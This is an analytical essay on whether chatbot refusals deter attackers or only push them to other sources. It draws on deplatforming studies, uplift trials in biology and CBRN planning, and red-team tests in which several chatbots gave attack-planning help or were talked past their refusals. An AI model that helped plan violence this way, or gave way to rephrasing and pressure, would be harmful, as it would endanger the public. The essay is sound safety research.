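Search engines and social networks are a closer comparison to chatbot refusals than bridges or airports. Companies have blocked searches, shown warnings and closed whole communities, and researchers have tracked what many of the users did next. If switching takes too little effort to matter (s = 1 and u = 0), activity that disappears from one site should turn up on another. But most researchers could see only the site that people left.

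### Searches for child abuse material after 2013

In July 2013, the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people using their search engines to find child sexual abuse material. The companies removed it from their indexes, filtered their results and showed warnings. *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (Hui, 2013) reports that by November Google had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms. Critics replied with a version of the substitution argument, that blocked users go elsewhere, as in The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter*.

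Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, tracked 72 search terms used mostly to look for this material. Their volume on Google fell by 67% in the year after July 2013, while searches for legal pornography held steady. Steel found neither a fall nor a matching rise on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced blocks like Google's.

This is good evidence against a mass move to other search engines. Google presumably handled far more of these English-language searches than Yandex did, so if even a small share of the blocked searchers had switched to Yandex, its numbers should have visibly risen. But some people had probably switched already. Americans searched Yandex for this material about 33 times as often as expected from their overall use of the site, and the steady volume suggests they did so before the blocks. The searchers most willing to change search engines may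 have left Google before the period Steel compared.

The 67% is not an estimate of how many people gave up. Steel had no data on file-sharing networks or anonymous sites, and acknowledges that the study can't distinguish people who stopped from people who moved there. Some people may also have switched search terms, since about a fifth of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in searches to the companies' changes. Searches began to fall in July, when the prime minister's demand made headlines, but the companies did not announce their changes until November. Fear of surveillance could explain part of the fall, because newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about internet monitoring in June.

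### Warnings on Pornhub in the UK

Pornhub introduced a milder obstacle in February 2021, when it began showing British users a warning if they entered a search term linked to child abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot with pre-written replies that directed them to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.2 million sessions in which a user triggered at least one warning between May 2022 and April 2023. In almost 82% of them, the user triggered only one warning. The researchers classed 5,637 sessions, about 0.3%, as persistent because repeated warnings seemed to make no difference.

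The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says in *Chatbot* that one warning "was enough to deter users in 82% of sessions". The data support a much weaker claim. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and many users might have searched only once even without a warning. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warnings began, so they couldn't check this. They also counted sessions, and one person can have several by using another device or a private browsing window. They point out that users who stopped may have decided Pornhub didn't have the material and looked for it on another site.

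Pornhub provided a better test in July 2023, when it switched the chatbot off for about four weeks and left only the written warning. That month, 0.0875% of searches triggered a warning, compared with 0.0803% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running. The chatbot may have reduced these searches by about 8%. But Pornhub had also reworded the warning between the two periods, and some users may have searched on other sites instead.

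In about 797,000 of the sessions, the user's first action triggered a warning, which suggests that many had come for illegal material. They typically stayed and watched legal videos, so some of them seem to have accepted a legal substitute, at least for that visit. Someone who wants help with an attack has no equally obvious harmless alternative, so this part of the result probably doesn't carry over to chatbots.

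### Communities that lost their platform

Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned several abusive communities in 2015. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that members who stayed on Reddit used far less hate speech, according to the summary in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020). *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) reports that many members of one community set up replacement forums, which Reddit quickly banned as well, while others left the site altogether. The people who left matter most for the substitution argument, but Reddit's data can't show what they did next.

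Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could follow some of them. They studied two communities that moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum linked to several mass murderers. Their counts cover the 120 days before and after each move. For the last two rows of the table, they matched people who kept the same username, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels.

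| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before → after | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments, before → after | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
| Typical change in posting by the same person | −43% | −31% |
| The same, for the most active quarter | −75% | −73% |

Both communities clearly lost members in the move, but the effect on posting is less clear. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that daily posts initially dropped by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. Posting then rose again, and over the full 120 days the incel forum had more posts than before, written by about an eighth as many people.

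The researchers interpret the drop in posting among the most active users as a sign that the bans did not energise a dedicated core. That may be right, but part of the pattern would appear without any ban. People chosen because they posted unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next. Consistent with this, the least active quarter posted more. The matched members of r/The_Donald also became more hostile, with the share of toxic posts rising by about 32%. The change in the incel forum was not statistically significant.

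A lone attacker would probably lose less by switching to another source of information than studies of online communities suggest. A new forum is worth less to the members who move there if most of the others don't follow, but an answer about a weapon is just as useful if nobody else reads it.

The best evidence that blocked users go elsewhere comes from the shutdown of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. It went offline in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and stayed down for more than six weeks. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panel data on 112,705 people's activity across many sites to see where users went. Similar sites such as Gab and Rumble grew, and Parler users' total activity on fringe sites did not fall.

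In the formula, s was close to 1. These users already had alternatives where they were welcome and which worked in much the same way. Whether a refused chatbot user has equally good alternatives depends largely on how many other chatbots would refuse the same request.

### Casual users and the committed few

A ban that drives away 90% of a community does little to prevent violence if the remaining 10% includes everyone who might commit it. The average user's behavior is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a determined attacker will do.

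In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi studied six occasions when Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. Afterwards, the organisations' remaining audience produced and viewed less hateful content on average. But those closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash in the short term, according to a summary published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. Thomas and Wahedi both worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. Engagement on Facebook also can't show whether anyone found the same material on another site.

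An academic study in HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities* shows the difference between casual and committed users more clearly. It examined a campaign to force a hate forum offline. The forum had outages for several weeks and then recovered, with total activity down by about half. Roughly 87% of the casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. If the danger comes mainly from the core, the 50% figure is more relevant, though it counts only members who remained active on the forum.

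*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examined Gettr, a rival to Twitter. Users whom Twitter had banned were more likely to stay active on Gettr than users who still had both accounts, though the two groups posted similar content. The ban may have made the banned users more committed to Gettr, or they may have stayed because they had no Twitter account to go back to.

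Shared beliefs may also matter. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared two communities that moved to a site called Voat after Reddit banned them. The conspiracy community coped better with the ban.

The jihadist channels on Telegram, a messaging app, are the closest of these cases to political violence. Europol, the European Union's police agency, led mass removals there in October 2018 and November 2019. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter compared the two in CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. The 2018 removals had only a modest effect. The 2019 removals greatly reduced both the number of posts and the number of people posting, and the effect had not worn off when the report was written.

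Supporters of the Islamic State group then scattered to more obscure apps, according to an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. They had preferred Telegram for its encryption and file sharing, so they probably lost convenience as well as an audience when they moved.

Similar users withstood the first operation but not the second, which suggests that it matters a great deal how firm an obstacle is, even for committed people. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that "determined" people respond equally to every obstacle. However, none of these studies counted attacks.

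### What people do after a chatbot refuses

Some direct evidence on chatbot users now exists, but none of the studies identifies people who were planning violence. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of chat logs to estimate whether a refusal makes people leave the conversation. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot replies, so Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked. For one model, this shrank the gap in leaving rates between refused and answered users from 21 percentage points to 3. The method relies on chatbots being partly random, so that the same model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one from another.

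Kireyev analysed 13 samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, including the one with the newest model, from 2025.

When people wrote again after a refusal, 58% of their next messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the chatbot into answering. In one sample with many repeat users, the model often produced the refused content soon afterwards. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who opened a second account after her ban, reportedly also got answers by asking again.

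These figures don't directly measure g, the share of refused attackers who give up. A user who left might have opened another chatbot, and a user who tried again might have given up after the second refusal. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a similar problem with chat logs, which often don't show whether someone left satisfied or gave up.

The logs also come from research-oriented services that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev included any conversation whose opening message scored above a very low threshold for risk, so many of the requests were probably harmless. A person preparing an attack has more reason to persist after a refusal than someone who wants a violent speech for a story, so the effect on attackers could be smaller than even these modest figures.

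One case shows a switch to other AI models after a refusal, but it involves an organisation rather than an individual. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the chatbot refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the user came back a few weeks later to update a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead. The group had probably used Chinese AI models running on its own computers.

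In its February 2026 report on misuse, OpenAI says the wider effort involves at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An operation of that size can easily find another model, but we can't infer much from that about an isolated teenager, who may not know what else to try.

### Time, errors and exposure

Changing sources can hinder an attacker mainly by taking time, causing more mistakes or attracting attention. The studies above measure almost none of these effects. They mostly measure how much people posted or searched, which reflects the combined effect of all the difficulties of switching on people's willingness to continue.

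None of the researchers measured how long users took to go elsewhere. Finding a single fact on another site might take seconds, while piecing together a complete plan from different pages might take days. The few weeks in the Chinese case can't be attributed to the refusal, because the group would have needed time to run its campaign anyway. The Florida State University case suggests that a delay matters most when someone is about to attack.

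Mistakes could hinder an attacker more than delays. A beginner who moves to a worse source may get wrong instructions and have no way of recognising them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of chatbots that decline because they don't know the answer, finds that users may prefer an incorrect answer to none. An impatient attacker might similarly settle for whatever another source provides. The studies of blocked searches and closed platforms did not measure the effect of such mistakes, which would require giving people the same task with different sources and checking their work.

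Exposure is harder to predict, because switching can make an attacker more or less visible. Asking strangers on a forum creates witnesses, one of whom might be a police officer, while running an open-weight model at home creates none. Potential offenders do seem to care about exposure. Scanlan and colleagues report that some people who contacted the helpline after a Pornhub warning feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison.

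Violent extremists have also changed platforms to avoid the police. After French authorities arrested Telegram's chief executive in 2024 and the company announced it would cooperate with law enforcement, many neo-Nazi groups that promote terrorism began moving to an encrypted alternative, according to *Telegram's legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024) by ISD, a research organisation that monitors extremism. In a separate analysis, ISD doubted that one such network's move would succeed, because the authorities had just arrested two of its leading figures. Fear of exposure evidently influenced where these groups went, but nobody has measured how much switching platforms changes an attacker's chance of getting caught.

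How much extra work refusals create depends on what the attacker uses instead. Someone who finds another chatbot that will answer everything has to search only once, while someone who has to rely on scattered web pages must search again for each new question, and a beginner with a complicated plan may have dozens.

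## Whether search engines and forums can replace a chatbot

The third premise of the substitution argument is that a search engine or forum would help a refused attacker as much as the chatbot would have (**Hs** = **Hc**). Researchers can test this premise more directly than the others by giving one group a language model and another only the internet, then setting both the same task. But nearly all such trials concern biological weapons, so the best evidence on bombs is older research into what terrorists learned from the internet alone.

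### What terrorists learned online before chatbots

By the mid-2000s, al-Qaeda sympathisers could find written instructions for almost anything they might want to attempt. Stenersen (2008) surveyed this material in *The Internet*. The largest collection contained about 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages, and its home page had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Much of the text came from published sources such as US Army manuals. Stenersen also found 27 instructional videos made by militants or their supporters. Twenty were clearly better than the rest, and all 20 came from Hezbollah and Hamas, both established armed groups.

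Stenersen concluded that this material was a "resource bank" for self-radicalised sympathisers and not a training camp, because al-Qaeda made little effort to teach anyone online. Even the best material had gaps. One set of videos left out essential steps, and she thought an amateur probably couldn't work out at least one of them. A chatbot might help more than a search engine there, since a searcher has to know what is missing before looking for it.

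In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney argues that attackers cannot learn everything they need from reading. He distinguishes abstract technical knowledge (the Greek *techne*) from practical skill gained through repetition (*mētis*). A manual can teach only the first. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney describes five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain and compares two groups of bombers. The doctors behind the 2007 car bombs in London and Glasgow failed, while the 2005 attack on London's transport network by less educated men killed 56 people, including the bombers.

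Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so the contrast may be due as much to good teaching as to practice, and a website provides neither. An expert cited by the Council on Foreign Relations similarly thinks the gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 could not have done so without training in a physical camp. According to Kenney, practice is also risky because neighbours and police officers may notice it, but plotters who avoid it to stay hidden make more mistakes.

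If the main obstacle is practical skill, a chatbot is not much better than a manual, because the user still has to practise. In that case **Hc** and **Hs** are both low and close together, and a refusal changes little. A refusal matters more when the attacker has the skill to carry out the plan but lacks some written knowledge.

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) examined how 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or died while carrying out an attack there, used the internet. Of these, 54% had learned online about some aspect of what they intended to do (76% from 2012 onwards), 32% had used online resources to prepare for an attack, and 10% had used them to get past a particular obstacle in their planning. These percentages are probably underestimates, because the researchers relied on public sources and counted missing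 information as a "no". Only about half of the convictions involved a planned attack.

One of their examples of getting past an obstacle is the 2007 car bombing, which Kenney uses as an example of failure. The attackers had researched bomb-making and bought some components online, but the bombs didn't work. So the 10% counts people who sought help with an obstacle, whether or not they got past it.

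The paper is inconsistent about whether lone actors or members of a cell were more likely to learn online. Its summary states that cell members were, but the detailed results give lone actors 2.64 times the odds of learning online. The detailed results fit the researchers' explanation that a cell can pool its members' skills, while a lone actor has to look things up. People who learned online were also more likely to meet fellow extremists in person, so the internet usually supplemented other sources.

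### How often self-taught attackers fail

Kenney's cases don't establish a failure rate for self-taught bomb-makers. A reliable rate would be hard to calculate because some failures go unnoticed and many plots end in arrest before anyone learns whether the device would have worked. Groups fail at this too, as the Barcelona cell did when it blew up its own house.

Better counts exist for more exotic weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use a database of plots in which someone apparently intended to release a harmful agent:

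| Type of weapon | Plots | Ended in actual use | Caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Plots can fail for any reason, including arrest, and the figures do not separate self-taught plotters from trained ones. Still, they show how rarely people who set out to use such weapons cause mass casualties. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, similarly cites more than 40 plots and incidents involving a single toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Indian police disrupted one of the latest in November 2025. A doctor had allegedly used search engines and at least one chatbot for his research, but investigators concluded that he had not yet managed to make the toxin.

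A high failure rate means a chatbot might help many of these people, but it doesn't show that one would. That depends on how many failed because they lacked information, rather than because they couldn't carry out the plan or got caught.

### The first trials

In 2024, RAND researchers published a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4. Meta tested its own model with teams that had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, and reported the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The results below, except Meta's, come from a summary by Gupta and colleagues.

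| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Meta, 2024 | Teams of two | No significant uplift |

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research and found that no study comparing a model against internet access had detected a significant increase in risk. For a while, this was good support for the third premise.

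These trials are out of date, because RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic ran new trials with eight to ten people per group, and planners scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these results were partly why Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. With groups that small, one or two unusually good or bad plans could shift the ratios a lot, but the direction of the results had changed since RAND's trials.

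### Novices in a laboratory

Because a written plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, the research organisation Active Site ran the comparison in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

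Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). By that measure the internet was an adequate substitute for a model, mainly because almost everyone in both groups failed.

The models seem to have helped people more with individual steps than with completing the whole process. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just short of significance). The group with models also succeeded at this about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps as well, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range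 was 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made success somewhat less likely.

Kenney's distinction explains part of this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show what careful handling looks like. But the distinction fits two other results less well. The models helped most with growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. The models did worst, often giving wrong answers, on a task that involved choosing the right materials from written information, though such a task ought to suit them.

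### Novices at a screen

On written problems, language models gave beginners a much larger advantage. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 57 novices work on difficult biology problems, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to three and a half.

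The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, so this doesn't show that the novices were as capable as virologists. The trial was also small. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants mostly did one long task each.

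The two groups scored about the same on only one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology exercise on which the internet group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this exercise. If that result is sound, much of the models' advantage on the other problems came from finding the right information. However, Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the exercise, and some models refused to help with it, so the similar scores may have had other causes.

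Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran the largest trial. They had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, a second used only ordinary internet searches, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing how they had been produced. The researchers called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

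Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift. This is a small piece of direct evidence that safeguards can remove a chatbot's advantage over search, at least for people who don't try hard to get around them. In the revision part of the trial, nobody got a second day without the model, so some plans may have improved simply because participants had four more hours.

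*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work, which is a reason not to average these results. Answering a question, writing a plan and handling equipment are different abilities, and a model can help a lot with one and hardly at all with another. According to the same paper, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting from AI and remain limited by what they can physically do. This roughly matches the laboratory trial's results.

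We can't learn much about forums from this, because Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them. A forum resembles a chatbot because users can ask for help, which these participants couldn't do. Stenersen describes jihadist sites where users put questions to self-appointed online "trainers", who could explain whatever a manual had left unclear. A knowledgeable trainer might be as good as a chatbot or better, but the user has to wait for a reply and trust a stranger. Only 8% of the convicted terrorists in Gill and colleagues' data communicated with other extremists through forums, and 9% through chat rooms.

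### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

When researchers find no significant difference between two groups, there may still be a real difference that the study couldn't distinguish from chance. In the laboratory trial, the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

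The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

To show that search engines are as good as chatbots, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, then test enough people to rule out anything larger. RAND's 15 teams were far too few for that. Amazon's trial comes closer because it set a threshold, but that threshold was the improvement needed to count as material uplift, rather than the largest difference the trial had to rule out. A plan could therefore improve by 9% of the scale and still count as showing no material uplift.

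The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes more than its study can show. The AI company Reflection had a small number of novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company wrote that because the sample was small and included a large outlier, it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But those limitations make that conclusion weaker too, and comparing two models with each other can't show whether either is better than a search engine.

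A firmer conclusion from the laboratory trial is that the models probably did not triple a beginner's chance of success at a typical task, since the top of the pooled range was 2.62. Some people had feared much larger effects.

But this finding is about the models of mid-2025 and the people who used them then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that caused trouble in their trial. People may also get better at using the models. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often outscored novices who had access to models, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. More capable models and more practised users would both increase **Hc**.

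Search engines now also display AI-written summaries, which both groups of researchers kept from their internet-only participants. That was the right choice for a clean experiment, but someone who turns from a chatbot to a search engine today may well get an answer from another language model. If that model would answer a question the chatbot refused, the trials may overstate how much a refused user loses.

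### Guns, knives and simple explosives

The five attackers with a publicly reported link to a chatbot used guns, a knife and explosives, not biological weapons. No published trial seems to have compared chatbots with search engines for planning attacks like these, which is a serious gap. The results from biology could overstate or understate how much a chatbot adds to a search engine for such attacks.

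Simple attacks require less learning. In Gill and colleagues' data, plotters who used or planned to use a bomb had 3.34 times the odds of having learned online, while people who committed arson or unarmed assaults were less likely to have done so. Earlier research they describe found that lone attackers in the United States learned online less often than those elsewhere, perhaps because they could get guns more easily. A search engine will nearly always be enough for an attacker who needs only a few simple facts.

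On the other hand, simple attacks don't have the obstacle that stopped most people in the laboratory, who often knew roughly what to do but couldn't get it to work. If a chatbot did improve the plan of an attacker who already has a gun, more of the improvement would turn into actual harm. Bombs are somewhere in between, because they require both written knowledge and practical skill, and a chatbot may supply much of the knowledge but little of the skill.

 

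Researchers could ask volunteers to plan a conventional attack, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and have experts score the plans without knowing which tool was used. The organisers would have to keep the plans secret. Researchers could also use a harmless practical task, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine, to measure how much faster beginners find and apply instructions with a chatbot. Neither design would reproduce the state of mind of someone preparing to kill, but both would be better than extrapolating from virology.

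### What a chatbot adds to a search

The best-supported advantage of a chatbot is that it gathers scattered facts into one answer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 93.5% of the novices with models reported using them for research, and the models gave no advantage in the one exercise where everyone already had the right document. Alexe similarly argues that in attack planning, chatbots combine public information but don't remove the physical obstacles. A chatbot can therefore be more useful than a search even when, as OpenAI said after the Las Vegas explosion, the facts are all public.

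There is also some evidence that chatbots save time. In the laboratory trial, the people with models grew cells sooner than the internet group and submitted their first requests for materials faster. But they were no more likely to request the right materials, and they were not significantly quicker on the other tasks. Speed would matter most to someone about to attack, as the Florida State University attacker was when he asked his last question.

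The evidence on correcting errors is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used AI to analyse what participants wrote, and estimated that having a model added 37 percentage points to the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error. The confidence interval runs from about 6 to 67 points, so the effect could be small or very large. In the laboratory, however, the models also introduced errors. People with models were still overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for the internet group. A chatbot's mistakes can also prevent harm, because an attacker who trusts a wrong answer may fail as a result.

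People mention tailored advice most often as a chatbot's advantage, but it has the least evidence behind it. A reporter for Mother Jones asked ChatGPT a question about firearms, without revealing a violent purpose, and immediately got a detailed list of advice and an offer to adapt it to his equipment. A search engine makes no such offer, but the reporter didn't check whether a search would have turned up the same advice. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the people with models uploaded photographs for the models to examine, which is a very personal form of help. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only a correlation, and people who were struggling may have uploaded more pictures. No trial has yet given one group tailored answers and another the same information in general form.

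Unlike a manual, a chatbot may also encourage users in response to what they say. These trials measured how well people performed tasks they had already agreed to attempt, not whether they became more willing to act.

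## Whether another chatbot will answer

If a refused user opens a rival chatbot instead of a search engine and it answers, the user may lose nothing, and **Hs** could be very close to **Hc**. The strength of the substitution argument's third premise therefore depends on how often other companies' chatbots refuse and how many of them an attacker tries.

### Ten chatbots and 720 responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, ran the best-known test of this with CNN. The test, published on March 11, 2026, used accounts created for 13-year-old users in the United States and Ireland, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots in November and December 2025. These included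 school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. Posing as these teenagers, the researchers hinted at a violent motive, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. They tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, or about 72 per chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

Each response was scored on whether it gave "actionable assistance" and whether it discouraged violence. About 75% gave actionable assistance, and 12% discouraged violence. The table combines figures from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* and Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026).

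| Chatbot | Responses that gave help |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | More than 50% each |
| ChatGPT | 61% |
| My AI (Snapchat) | About 46% |
| Claude | About 30% |

The five chatbots in the third row must have averaged a little over 80% for the overall figure to be 75%. With 72 responses per chatbot, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. My AI may therefore have fallen below 50% by chance, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too large to be due to chance.

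Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, slightly more often than it refused, so it must sometimes have discouraged it without refusing. The other nine chatbots discouraged violence about 5% of the time on average.

Meta said it had fixed the problem. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer runs Gemini. OpenAI called the test's method "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved ChatGPT's detection and refusals.

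OpenAI's criticism is partly fair, because the 75% covers very different kinds of help. CCDH's examples range from advice about which weapons are deadlier to maps of a school, which anyone can find in seconds, so refusing to provide a map would change almost nothing. The test also had no comparison with a search engine, so it measured the chatbots' willingness to help, not how much they would help an attacker. But this doesn't explain why Claude refused nearly 70% of the same requests while ChatGPT helped with 61%. Under OpenAI's own rules, a user who reveals a violent purpose should get less help than other people, and according to CCDH these users had given plenty of clues.

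Google's point about newer models is also fair. The 75% figure is a poor estimate for the chatbots of December 2026, but it roughly describes what was available to the people who carried out attacks in 2025.

### What later tests found

On April 14, 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones posed as someone preparing for a mass shooting, without saying outright that he planned to kill anyone. In one conversation, ChatGPT's answers became guarded and it stopped helping. In another, it gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics, with a lot of encouragement, before its answers became guarded again. A threat assessment expert who read the full exchange said the safeguards were sporadic at best. OpenAI declined to answer questions about the test in late April and again in May, but said it had already strengthened its safeguards.

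One reporter's trial of one chatbot is too little evidence to estimate a refusal rate, but it suggests that the Tumbler Ridge attacker's experience was not a fluke, since in both cases the closest substitute for ChatGPT was ChatGPT itself.

Also in April, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators worked around the safeguards and tested each chatbot only once. The result shows that capable, persistent people could get past the refusals of four leading companies' chatbots, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. All four companies told the GAO that they had since made improvements.

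The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has run the largest tests. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results for 27 models in July. The testers asked almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses, without follow-ups. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then gave the content anyway, so a company that counted every reply beginning with a refusal would have reported 72%. Two of the 27 models were altered versions that almost never refuse. Without them, the full refusal rate would be about 61%, if every model got the same number of questions.

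In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) explains how the organisation he runs judged whether an answer was useful. The testers ran automated web searches on the same question, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much the chatbot's answer added. About a third of the responses gave help beyond what the searches had found. This measure is more relevant than CCDH's, but no one had to carry out a task using the answers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with chatbots did no better at completing the whole process than beginners with the internet alone, so graders could easily overestimate how much a good answer helps.

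Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds because a real user would ask again after a refusal. His figures for the models' willingness to help very likely are lower bounds, but it doesn't follow that his figures for the amount of uplift are too.

By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) defines failing as scoring below 90 out of 100 or giving a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is about right when an attacker needs only one answer, though it is harsh on a model that refused hundreds of other requests. Roughly 50 models passed, so companies can evidently train models to refuse such requests reliably, at least when the user doesn't persist after a refusal.

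### The weakest-source problem

Suppose five chatbots each refuse a certain request 90% of the time, independently of one another. A user who tries all five has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of being refused by all of them. If one chatbot instead refuses only 10% of the time and the other four stay the same, that chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%, so about 93% of users who try all five get an answer.

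Making the strict chatbots stricter would hardly help. If one of them refused 99% of the time instead of 90%, the share of users who get only refusals would rise from 6.6% to 7.2%. If the weakest chatbot refused 90% of the time, that share would rise to 59%.

Perplexity, the weakest chatbot in CCDH's test, never refused. Anyone who asked it similar questions in late 2025 would probably have got some help, regardless of what Anthropic or OpenAI did.

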